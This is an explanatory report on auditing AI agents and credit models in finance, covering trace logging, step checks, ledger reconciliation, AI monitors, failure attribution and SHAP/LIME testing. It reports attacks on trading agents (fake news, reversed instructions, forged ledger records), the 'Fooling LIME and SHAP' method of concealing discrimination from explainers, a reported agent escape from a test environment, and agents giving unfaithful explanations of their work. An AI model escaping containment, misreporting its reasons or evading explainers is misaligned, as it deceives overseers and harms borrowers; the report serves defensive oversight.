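| Permissions | May read this borrower's file, may not change the loan system |
| Action | Sent $160m to the calculator |
| State before and after | Draft memo without a ratio, then with a ratio of 3.0 times |

This record shows that the agent took the only figure its search returned and did not calculate EBITDA from the accounts. For an agent that trades or makes payments, the last row should contain the cash and holdings in each account before and after the action.

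The Financial Stability Board's draft also suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision and how it interpreted success. The record of how it interpreted success would show, for example, that the agent regarded the task "find EBITDA" as complete once it had found any figure with that name. The recorded reasoning should be read with more caution, because it may not reflect what determined the choice. The draft also recommends giving each agent its own identifier, which lets investigators distinguish its actions from those of other agents and staff. In a response to the draft, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, proposed also recording the agent's memory, any work it delegates and the points at which people approve its actions.

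In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much different parts of a trace help in finding the cause of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that worked on general questions and software problems. Experts marked the step that caused each failure and the component responsible, such as a planner or a search module. The researchers then had an AI investigator look for both, with some of the information removed.

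| Information available to the investigator | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No task description, settings or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each step received as input | 56% | 19% |
| Neither of these | 54% | 17% |

A log that keeps only the agent's replies is easy to store but omits information that would nearly double the chance of finding the faulty step. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older collection of 184 failed runs that contains only outputs. They judged that in at least 21% of those runs, developers could not reliably locate the fault.

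They captured the inputs by putting a small program between each agent and its language model and recording everything that passed through. A lender can do the same if it runs the agent itself. The agent should not have permission to edit the record, since investigators may need it to check the agent's account of its work.

### Stopping the EBITDA error between two steps

A step check tests an intermediate result before the next step uses it. The table follows the EBITDA figure through the lending case, using the default rates and the 40% loss on default from the earlier example.

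| Step | Agent's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch documents | Accounts and presentation | The same |
| 2. Extract EBITDA | $160m | $120m |
| 3. Divide debt by EBITDA | 3.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 4. Compare with the limit of 3.5 | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| 5. Estimate yearly default probability | 2% | 5% |
| 6. Calculate expected yearly loss | 0.8% of the loan | 2% of the loan |
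| 7. Write the recommendation | Approve | Refuse or refer |

Five of the agent's seven results are wrong because of step 2. Steps 3 to 7 all follow correctly from what came before, so a program that only tests whether each step follows from the previous one will pass them.

The useful check comes between steps 2 and 3, where ordinary code can compare the $160m with the policy's definition and the accounts, as it would for a finished memo. If no credit officer has approved the adjustments, the program stops the run and passes the file to an officer.

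Checking this early matters most when the agent acts before it finishes the analysis, for instance by sending the borrower a provisional offer after step 4. The officer also sees the disputed figure without a fluent memo in favor of the loan.

When every step is checked, false alarms compound in the same way as errors. If a program checks 100 steps and each check has a 1% chance of flagging a correct step, 63% of faultless runs will raise at least one alarm. Staff do better to check only the few values that determine the decision. Suppose there are five of these, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. All five will be right in 95% of runs, or in 99.5% if checks catch and correct nine out of ten errors.

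Some steps have no simple check. Code can test whether the agent used the right EBITDA, but not whether it chose the right business risks to discuss.

### What happens when a trading agent's inputs are wrong

Errors can do more damage when an agent acts on its own results day after day. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) deliberately disturbed trading agents and measured the consequences. They divide an agent into four components: gathering market information, forming a strategy, tracking the portfolio and executing trades. Their published experiments disturb the first three.

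They tested two types of agent. An adaptive agent decides for itself which tools to use and in what order, while a procedural agent goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Each began with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index, using replayed market data from 1 to 31 October. The researchers introduced one disturbance at a time:

- fake news, with real share prices left unchanged
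- instructions with the signals for buying and selling reversed
- false trades added to the agent's stored records
- a wrong holding reported to the agent whenever it looked up its position in a particular stock

Drawdown is the largest fall in a portfolio's value from an earlier peak. Concentration here is the largest share of the portfolio that the agent ever held in one stock.

| Agent and disturbance | Return | Drawdown | Concentration |
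|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, undisturbed | 7.8% | 2.3% | 39% |
| Adaptive, real news added | 11.6% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Adaptive, fake news | 5.3% | 4.9% | 77% |
| Adaptive, reversed instructions | 0.9% | 8.1% | 100% |
| Adaptive, false trades | 1.9% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Adaptive, wrong holding | 9.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Procedural, undisturbed | 0.9% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Procedural, fake news | 5.8% | 1.0% | 19% |
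| Procedural, reversed instructions | 0.6% | 1.8% | 16% |
| Procedural, false trades | −0.2% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Procedural, wrong holding | −61.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

The wrong holding raised one agent's return and lowered the other's. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than it had without the disturbance. Anyone who judged it by its return would have concluded that it was working well.

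The procedural agent's input always showed that it owned some of the stock, so the agent kept selling. The researchers allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The agent's short position grew, its total exposure averaged about 6.5 times the value of the portfolio, and the $5,000 shrank to $1,929.

Only one of the eight disturbed runs in the table had a drawdown above 10%, although the paper's summary reports large drawdowns for both types of agent. It is unclear whether the fake news caused the adaptive agent's high concentration, because real news had already raised it to 80%. The effect of fake news on the procedural agent is also unclear. Yan and colleagues describe that agent's 5.8% return under fake news as close to normal, but their other tables put its undisturbed return at about 1%, and they give no result for it with real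 news.

The experiment covers a single month in which the market rose, and it leaves out trading fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained). The tables give one result per condition, with no range from repeated runs. The procedural agent's undisturbed return is 0.91% in two tables and 0.99% in another, so its fall to 0.57% under reversed instructions may mean little. The 61% loss is too large to dismiss in this way, but it shows only how bad an uncorrected record can be for one agent, not how often such faults occur in practice.

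### Reconciling the agent's ledger

Yan and colleagues left the true trading record intact in a separate file. Checking against that file would have exposed the wrong holding at the agent's next decision. They recommend such checks but did not test them.

Firms call this comparison reconciliation. For each stock, a program calculates:

closing holding = opening holding + purchases − sales

It then compares the result with the broker's record before the agent places another order. If the agent's ledger shows no shares and the broker shows ten, the program blocks the order until someone finds out why they differ. The program should check cash the same way.

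In another experiment, Yan and colleagues fed the adaptive agent false prices, and it sold all its shares on 23 October. The next day, it reported that it still held nine Apple shares and decided to do nothing. Nobody had altered its stored holdings, so a check for outside tampering would have missed the error.

The other record must come from outside the agent. In the experiment with false trades, the agent read its holdings from files that already contained those trades, so its ledger and its files would have matched even though the trades were false. Timing differences can cause false alarms, for example when the broker has filled an order but not yet reported it. Matching trades by order number and allowing a short delay prevents many of these alarms.

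A lender can reconcile in a similar way. Suppose its loan system shows another $30m lent to the company last week, after the date of the accounts. The agent's debt figure of $480m is out of date, and leverage is 510 ÷ 120 = 4.25 times. Reconciliation would reveal the missing loan but not the wrong EBITDA, because the loan system doesn't record the borrower's earnings.

### Unusual sequences and work outside the task

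Staff can also look for runs that differ from the agent's normal pattern. Before launch, they record how many steps a run usually takes, which tools the agent calls and in what order. After launch, a program flags a run that takes 130 steps instead of the usual 20 to 40, repeats the same search many times or writes a recommendation before opening the accounts. In *TradeTrap*, the reversed instructions increased the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391 in the month, or from about 2 to 17 per trading day. A daily count of trades would have shown the increase well before the end of the month.

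A run may be unusual but correct, for example because a borrower with 40 subsidiaries takes longer to analyse than a family business. Errors can also occur in runs that look ordinary, as the one in the lending case probably would. In that case, a rule requiring the agent to open the notes to the accounts before it calculates leverage would be more useful than a general search for odd patterns. Staff also need to measure the normal pattern again whenever they give the agent new tools or instructions.

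Actions outside the task are often easier to define. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends watching for agents that query databases they don't need or open more customer records than the task requires. An agent assessing one borrower doesn't need to open another borrower's file, so a program can raise an alert as soon as a different customer number appears in a tool call. The agent's permissions should block the call, but staff still need to know about the attempt.

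Agents have already gone far outside their tasks in other fields. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Someone reviewing only the agent's final answers could easily miss such behaviour.

Alerts take time to act on, so some limits have to work automatically. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and rated how well each could foresee a crash, react to it, contain losses and recover afterwards. Twelve received no credit on at least one of these measures, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

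Seven of the designs had published code, but none of it enforced a maximum position or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) outside the language model. This is less of a concern because none of the seven could place real orders, but a firm that copies one of these designs would have to add the limits itself. It should read the code as well as the paper, because four of the seven releases lacked a component that their documentation described.

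Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that sold when prices fell. These agents deepened a crash from 9.2%, about the size of the American "flash crash" of 2010, to 17.3%. Hard limits on losses, imposed outside the model, removed the effect. The simulation shows that agents can together worsen a crash even when each one follows its strategy correctly, though it can't show how large the effect would be in a real market.

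### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once staff know that a run has failed, they have to find the step responsible. *FALAT* (2026) defines the decisive error as one that, if corrected, would make the final result right. In the lending case, that error is the extraction of $160m. Replacing that figure with $120m changes the recommendation, but redoing the division does not.

Chen and colleagues use a slightly different definition. They look for the earliest point when failure becomes inevitable, and they consider whether a later step was supposed to catch the error. If the lender's agent includes a reviewing module that should compare EBITDA with the policy, the decisive failure is the module's missed check. The lender has reason to fix both the extraction and the review. Two studies can report different accuracy partly because they define the faulty step differently.

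In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave current language models failed runs from Who&When and asked them to identify the faulty step. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right step in short runs | Right step in long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
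| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

These scores are far better than guessing, which would find roughly one faulty step in 9 or one in 29. They are still too low for a lender to accept a model's answer without checking it. The table is a poor guide to which model is best. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so the gap between 25% and 39% is four runs.

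Specialised methods do somewhat better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that filters out irrelevant details before a model looks for the fault. The best combination tested found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the fault than their answers reveal. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a trace. Qwen 7B found the faulty step in 14% of short runs with the best of three ways of asking, while the probe found it in 48%. Part of the gap may arise because the probe, unlike the model, was trained on runs with the faulty step marked. To use a probe, a lender would need its own marked runs and access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models rarely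 give.

Even experts find the task hard. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the annotators discussed the uncertain cases, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the exact step.

All these tests start from a run already known to have failed. In Chen and colleagues' main results, the investigator also had the correct final answer. Without it, the share of faulty steps located fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The tasks were not loan analyses. A lender's agent with seven fixed steps should be easier to investigate than one that plans its own work.

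Rerunning part of the task helps to locate the faulty step. Chen and colleagues let an investigator restart a run from a suspected step and test what would have happened with a change. This raised the share of faulty steps located from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, but a lender has an advantage when a policy specifies the exact intermediate value. Its staff can insert $120m after step 2, let the agent continue and see whether the recommendation changes. Staff should repeat the test several times with each figure, because a language model's output can vary from run to run.

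### Monitoring an agent with another AI system

People can't read every step when agents do a large volume of work. If a lender's agent writes 200 memos a month and takes 100 steps for each, it produces 20,000 steps a month. At 30 seconds per step, reading them would take 167 hours. The Financial Stability Board's draft gives this scale as a reason firms may need another AI system to monitor an agent. Under the draft, the firm and its staff remain accountable when a machine does the monitoring.

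An AI monitor can detect problems that fixed rules miss, such as an agent that searches for evidence in favour of a loan but ignores a warning from the auditor. But like a second model that reviews a finished memo, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

Monitoring the agent takes additional computation. If the monitor reads a 100-step trace once, at the end, it reads 100 steps but can't stop the agent from acting before then. If it rereads the whole trace so far after every step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. A monitor that keeps a running summary has less to read, but the summary may omit the detail that matters.

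False alarms are another problem. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its 20,000 steps wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong steps and 2% of the right ones. The monitor then raises 160 correct alarms and 396 false ones, or about two false alarms per memo. Staff who see that many may stop reading them. If the monitor can block the agent, each false alarm also delays sound work.

There is little evidence on how well such monitors perform in finance. The fault-location results suggest caution, because those models were told that the run had failed, which made their task easier than a monitor's. Wang and Saxena also had language models rate the 15 trading designs, and the models disagreed with the two human experts on 53% of judgments. Rating a design is different from monitoring a live agent, and experts can be wrong too, but the result is a reason to test a monitor before relying on it.

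The lender can run that test on copies of old traces. It replaces the correct EBITDA with an adjusted figure in some copies, leaves the others unchanged, and counts how often the monitor flags traces in each group. Some of the altered traces should contain errors that staff have never described to the monitor, because ordinary code can already catch the errors they know how to define.

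## Explaining which inputs drove a predictive model

In the lending case, the trace records that the agent sent a leverage ratio of 3.0 times to a predictive model and received a default probability of 2%. It does not show how the model produced that probability, because the model uses a single calculation that may combine hundreds of inputs. Analysts investigate that calculation with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

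### Global and local explanations

A global explanation of a credit model identifies the main drivers of its forecasts across all borrowers, while a local explanation covers the forecast for one borrower. Analysts often build a global explanation by averaging the size of each input's local contributions, ignoring their signs. If leverage raises the forecast by 3 percentage points for half the borrowers and lowers it by 3 for the other half, the plain average is zero, but the average size is 3 points.

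Averages can hide rare errors. Suppose an input wrongly adds 10 points to the forecast for one borrower in 100 and has no effect on the others. Its average contribution is 0.1 points, so it will be near the bottom of any global ranking. Staff would have to look at the local explanations for the affected borrowers to find the error.

### Shapley values

The most widely used attribution methods in credit come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. Data scientists treat a model's inputs as the members and its forecast as the earnings.

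Suppose a model of small-business loans has two inputs, high leverage (A) and recent late payments (B). It predicts a 10% chance of default for a company with neither, 14% with A alone, 12% with B alone and 22% with both. The contribution of each input depends on which one the analyst adds first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
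| A, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 |
| B, then A | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **7** | **5** |

The two values add up to the 12-point rise from 10% to 22%. On its own, A adds 4 points and B adds 2. The other 6 points appear only when a company has both problems, and the method splits them equally between the two inputs.

That equal split is a convention, and it is easy to misread. Without the late payments, the forecast would fall by 8 points, to 14%, because the whole interaction would disappear. A credit officer who sees that late payments contributed 5 points might expect it to fall only to 17%.

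For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is the average, over all orders, of:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Here S is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and v is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in brackets. With 300 inputs there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to work through one by one.

### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals

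SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, makes the calculation practical. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP replaces omitted inputs with values from reference data, usually a sample of other borrowers. The general version estimates the contributions from a limited number of combinations of inputs, while faster versions use the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

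*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes the result as one model explaining another. The explanatory model is a simple sum that matches the complex model's forecast for one borrower, for example 10 + 7 + 5 = 22. The paper suggests that lenders could use such sums to tell applicants why they were rejected.

*Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026), which uses SHAP to compare how different kinds of data affect default forecasts, lists three properties of the method. Contributions add up to the model's output (local accuracy), an input with no influence gets zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that an input adds more in every combination of inputs, its contribution cannot fall (consistency). The paper overstates these properties when it claims that they "ensure the fairness and reliability" of the explanations. They are rules for dividing the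 model's output among its inputs, and the contributions can add up exactly even when the model discriminates.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) measures how the forecast responds to changes in one borrower's data. It makes many altered copies of the data, runs the predictive model on each and fits a simple model to the forecasts, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the forecast rises by about 3 points when leverage rises from 4.0 to 5.0 times, LIME reports a slope of roughly 3 for leverage.

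A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender refuses any company with a forecast above 15%. The company at 22% would have got its loan if it had made no late payments, which would have lowered its forecast to 14%, or if it had had ordinary leverage, which would have lowered it to 12%. Both explanations are correct, so an officer who sees only one may blame the wrong problem.

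### What attributions can reveal

A model's reliance on an input that should not matter is often the easiest fault to find. Suppose the loan data include the department that last handled each file. The lender moved troubled loans to its recovery department, so this field is almost a record of who defaulted. The model looks extremely accurate in tests, but SHAP ranks the department first among its inputs. A new applicant's loan cannot have gone to the recovery department yet, so the model will make its forecast without the information it relied on most.

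A contribution can also have the wrong sign. If LIME shows that more late payments lower the predicted risk, someone may have coded the column backwards. Or loan officers may have approved late payers only when they offered strong collateral, so those borrowers did default less often. In that case the model has learned a true pattern, but it will underestimate the risk of a late payer with no collateral. Staff have to read some of the files to tell which explanation is right. Developers can prevent the problem with a monotonic constraint, which forces the predicted risk to rise or stay level as late payments increase.

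Counterfactuals help find sudden jumps in a model's output. If raising a company's annual sales from $20.0m to $20.1m cuts its forecast from 22% to 14%, the model has probably fitted a chance pattern in its training data.

Attributions may also reveal an error before any loan defaults. Suppose a data supplier starts sending a zero whenever it has no record of a company's payments. The average contribution of late payments drops from 5 points to 1 that day, although the resulting bad loans may take a year to appear. Counting zeros would reveal the same fault, but a lender that monitors 300 inputs for statistical drift gets many alarms. Attributions help its staff decide which changes affect the forecasts enough to investigate first.

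Attributions do not reveal concept drift, such as a rise in defaults after interest rates go up. A fixed model with fixed reference data gives the same forecast and the same attributions whenever it receives the same inputs, so its attributions will not reflect the change until someone retrains it on newer loans.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked the SHAP values of a credit model from year to year. In economic downturns, income and employment status became more influential and the credit score less so. At most one of the ten most important inputs was replaced between the lists compared, but their order was less stable. The paper's rank correlations (Kendall's tau, between 0.758 and 0.912) imply that between 4% and 12% of all pairs of inputs swapped order.

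The paper interprets this reordering as drift in the model's reasoning, but a different mix of borrowers could also produce it. These figures are also not evidence of early warning, which would require the attributions to change before accuracy fell. They do suggest that an alarm should depend on large changes in contributions, because some reordering is normal.

In the lending case, an accurate attribution would still miss the error. Suppose leverage is the model's only input and its average forecast across the lender's borrowers is 2.6%. For the company, the model received 3.0 times and returned 2%, so leverage contributed −0.6 points. With the correct ratio of 4.0 times, the forecast would have been 5% and the contribution +2.4 points. SHAP explains what the model did with the number it received, but cannot check that number against the accounts. It can still help, because an officer who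 knows that the company has heavy debts may object to a memo in which leverage counts in the company's favour. The size of the change from 2% to 5% is also a good reason to trace the leverage figure to its source.

### Correlated inputs, reference data and chance

Many financial inputs move together, which makes it unclear how to share the credit between them. Suppose a model uses only leverage, and high leverage raises its forecast from 10% to 22%. The data also include the borrower's interest burden, which the model ignores but which has always moved exactly in line with leverage. The attributions depend on how the program treats a missing input:

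| Treatment of a missing input | Leverage | Interest burden |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with other borrowers' values | 12 points | 0 points |
| Estimate it from the inputs that are present | 6 points | 6 points |

When the program estimates missing inputs, it can infer either input from the other. Whichever is added first raises the forecast by the full 12 points, so each gets 6 on average. This gives half the credit to an input the model never uses, which could cause a false alarm if the lender is checking for a prohibited input. Replacement avoids this but can create impossible borrowers, such as a company with enormous debts and almost no interest to pay. If a model uses both inputs, its forecasts for such companies are untested extrapolations, and the attributions depend on them.

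An attribution measures an input's contribution relative to reference data, so different reference data can produce different but equally correct results. For a company with leverage of 4.0 times and a forecast of 5%, leverage contributes 2.4 points compared with the lender's average borrower, 3 points compared with companies at 3.0 times, and nothing compared with others at 4.0 times. If the lender updates its reference sample every month, contributions can drift even when the model and the borrower have not changed, so the sample should be kept in the version record.

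SHAP estimates also vary by chance when the program samples combinations of inputs. If the true contributions of leverage and late payments are 7 and 5 points, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, late payments will appear more important in about one run out of four. More samples reduce this variation, but retraining the model can also change the attributions, especially when correlated inputs can replace one another. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, point out that researchers have paid little attention to whether SHAP explanations stay consistent across model runs, despite the method's popularity in credit. A lender can separate the two causes by repeating the explanation on an unchanged model, then comparing the results with explanations of retrained versions.

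### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One participant described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against refusal under another.

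The researchers used such complaints to develop measures of agreement between explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also hold the same position in both. If one method's top three inputs are, in order, leverage, late payments and sales, and another's are late payments, leverage and cash, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is zero.

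They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. The methods disagreed more on a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs than on a criminal justice data set with seven, possibly because more inputs allow more rankings. Disagreement was also at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. This suggests that attributions are least consistent for the models that most need explaining, although the credit data set is small by a bank's standards.

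SHAP and LIME can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model predicts 2% for any leverage up to 3.5 times and 5% for anything above it. For a company at 5.0 times, SHAP gives leverage a contribution of 3 percentage points compared with companies below the threshold. If LIME is limited to small changes, it gives leverage a slope of zero, because the forecast is the same at 4.9 and 5.1 times.

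Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. The researchers chose pairs with varying levels of agreement, so the study does not show how common conflicts are. A better way to settle a conflict is to change the disputed input, keep the borrower's data plausible and run the model again.

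*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another approach, which is to make agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training a model. This could spare staff some confusing reports. But after developers train a model to make two methods agree, that agreement is no longer good evidence that either method is right.

### Explanations that hide what a model does

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built models whose explanations concealed discrimination. They exploited the fact that both methods question a model using altered data, which often looks unlike any real person's. For the German loan data, the deception worked as follows:

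1. The researchers built a model that classified applicants by gender alone.
2. They built a harmless model that used the loan rate as a percentage of income.
3. They trained a detector to distinguish real applicants from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce.
4. They combined the three, so that real applicants went to the discriminatory model and altered copies went to the harmless one.

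LIME and SHAP mostly received the harmless model's answers, so gender could disappear from the inputs they listed as important while the real decisions still depended on it. The researchers had similar success with data on criminal justice and crime rates.

A supplier would have to cheat to produce such a model, and comparing the approval rates of men and women would be a simpler way to catch it than examining its explanations. The comparison would expose a model this extreme immediately, because the model still discriminates in its real decisions. The experiment also matters for honest lenders. Any model can behave differently on implausible data than on real borrowers, so an attribution based on such data may be wrong even when nobody intended to deceive.

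### Models that people can understand by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should use models that people can follow directly, such as scorecards and short decision trees, instead of trying to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

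Defenders of complex models reply that these models often predict better, as Krishna and colleagues note. In the two-input example, a scorecard that added the separate effects of leverage and late payments would predict 10 + 4 + 2 = 16% for a company with both, while the complex model predicts 22%. If the higher figure is right, the scorecard underestimates the risk of the companies most likely to default. Rudin answers that this advantage is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared inputs, as they usually do in credit. An analyst who knows about the interaction can also add it to the scorecard as an extra line. Complex models have the greatest advantage when there are many interactions that nobody has thought of.

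Evidence from credit data is mixed on whether complex models predict better than simpler ones. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 prediction methods on eight retail credit data sets in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2015), and several of the complex ones predicted default more accurately than logistic regression. But Rudin's team built an understandable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones they tried, using data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit that the credit-scoring company FICO released in 2018. Public data sets like these have far fewer inputs than some lenders use, so neither result settles how much accuracy a particular lender would gain from a complex model.

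The Financial Stability Board's draft reports that the retail lender's new model, with hundreds of inputs, performed "somewhat better" in initial tests than the simpler model it was meant to replace. The draft also describes a large international bank whose machine-learning model for trading did not consistently beat the existing model in tests, including tests of stability. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

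A lender can run both a simple scorecard and a complex model on its own past borrowers and examine the cases where they disagree. Suppose 200 of these borrowers had high leverage and late payments, and the scorecard predicts 32 defaults among them while the complex model predicts 44. If the scorecard were right and defaults were independent, 44 or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that the interaction between leverage and late payments is real. A count near 32 would suggest that the complex model has learned a false pattern. Even if the lender never uses the scorecard to make decisions, staff can use the comparison to find the forecasts that most need checking.

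### What regulators expect

The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends choosing the more explainable model when performance does not differ significantly. It accepts limited explainability where better predictions justify it, as in some fraud detection, but calls for more explainability where a system strongly influences decisions about customers, such as whether to lend. Firms can compensate for low explainability with more testing, tighter limits on use or a challenger model (an alternative run alongside the deployed one). The draft says that if these controls cannot reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm should consider a more explainable model even if it predicts less well. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final October text still recommends more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible,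 or compensating controls.

The draft warns against relying on a single explanation method and suggests combining two or more, which it calls triangulation. This works best when the methods have different weaknesses. The same trick can make both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between SHAP and a comparison of real borrowers' outcomes.

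A report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also distinguishes between uses. It rates the need for explainability as high for credit underwriting and low for summarising documents, according to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. The lending case combines both uses, because the agent read a document to get the number that determined a credit decision.

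Supervisors also need ways to examine banks' models. In August 2025, BIS launched Project Noor with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority; the Financial Stability Board also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner. According to BIS's *Project Noor* (2025), the partners will build a prototype that helps supervisors see which factors influenced a decision, how sensitive the decision is to changes, and whether a model treats similar customers consistently. Banks remain responsible for explaining their own models, and the project does not aim to set definitive standards. A year after the launch, BIS still listed the project as ongoing, with no results on its project page. A convincing test of the prototype would include models with known faults, including some models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, and would report how many of the faults supervisors found.

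## Testing a language model's reasons

Feature attribution suits a predictive model with a fixed list of inputs. The language model in the lender's agent reads whole documents and can state its reasons. A credit officer can ask why the agent reported leverage of 3.0 times, but the answer is more text from the same model, so the officer has to test whether it is true.

### Explanations, reasoning text and computation

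When people talk about a language model's reasons, they may mean the explanation it writes after answering, the reasoning text it writes beforehand (also called a chain of thought), or the internal computation that produces every word. In the lending case, these might look like this:

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | "The presentation gives EBITDA of $160m. 480 ÷ 160 = 3.0, which is below 3.5." |
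| Explanation | "Leverage, calculated from the audited accounts, is within policy, and the order book is growing." |
| Internal computation | The arithmetic that made "$160m" a more probable next word than "$120m" |

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The explanation in the table is plausible but unfaithful, because the agent never calculated EBITDA from the accounts.

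A language model keeps no log of its computation to consult when someone asks for its reasons. It writes the explanation from the file, the memo and the patterns it learned in training. Analysts usually justify a leverage ratio by pointing to the accounts, so the model may do the same even if it got the ratio elsewhere. If developers also reward the model for explanations that people like, it may learn to sound more professional without becoming more accurate.

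Reasoning text is more closely linked to the answer, because each word the model writes becomes an input for the words that follow. Once the agent has written "EBITDA of $160m", it will probably divide by 160. But the computation behind each later word can also use the whole file directly, so a fact can affect the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning text. The opening words may also make approval very likely, so that the rest of the text only justifies it.

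Some financial research measures how convincing explanations are. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), mortgage underwriters and consumers preferred a tuned model's explanations for qualities such as clarity and trust. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) reports a "faithfulness" score for a trading agent, but three raters assigned it by reading the agent's traces, and nobody changed the inputs to see whether the decision changed. A polished false explanation could score well on either measure. Whether an explanation is true also matters legally. Pratama and Tseng point out in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) that in most jurisdictions, applicants refused credit have a right to know why, and supervisors have an interest in whether the stated reason is the real one.

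A language model may misstate reasons even when it is given the correct ones. Pratama and Tseng built a model to predict loan defaults from 32,581 consumer loan applications and used SHAP and LIME to find the main drivers of each forecast. They then gave the top four drivers to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, and asked for a two- or three-sentence explanation. In the case they audited, Phi-2 described three of the four drivers as raising the risk when they lowered it. This is a single case with an old, small model, so it does not establish an error rate. A program can easily catch such errors by comparing each stated direction with the sign of the driver's attribution score.

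### Changing a fact and asking again

The basic test of a stated reason is to change the factor it cites and see whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026) describes a version for reasoning text, in which the tester changes the factors presented as decisive and checks whether the new answer is the one the reasoning implies. A companion test changes something that does not appear in the text, which should not affect the answer.

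The lender could test the explanation of its memo in this way (the results are invented):

| Change to the file | Expected from a faithful explanation | Agent's new result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise adjusted EBITDA from $160m to $200m | Leverage stays the same | 2.4 times instead of 3.0 |
| Make the order book shrink | A weaker case for the loan | Same recommendation |
| Remove the name of the company's well-known owner | No change | Refers the file to an officer |
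| Add a sentence about the head office | No change | No change |

The new leverage figure disproves the claim that the agent calculated EBITDA from the accounts. The owner's name affected the recommendation, but the explanation did not mention it, and nobody would have discovered its influence by reading the memo more carefully.

The result for the order book is ambiguous. If low leverage is enough for approval on its own, a growing order book could have counted in the borrower's favour even though changing it did not change the decision. Staff can repeat the test on a file where leverage is just under the limit, so that other facts are more likely to affect the decision.

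Random variation can also mislead a tester. If the agent reports a ratio of 3.0 in 70% of runs on the unchanged file, a single rerun on the edited file will give a different ratio 30% of the time even if the edit had no effect. If ten reruns on the edited file all give a different ratio, chance is not a reasonable explanation, because an edit with no effect would produce that result only about six times in a million.

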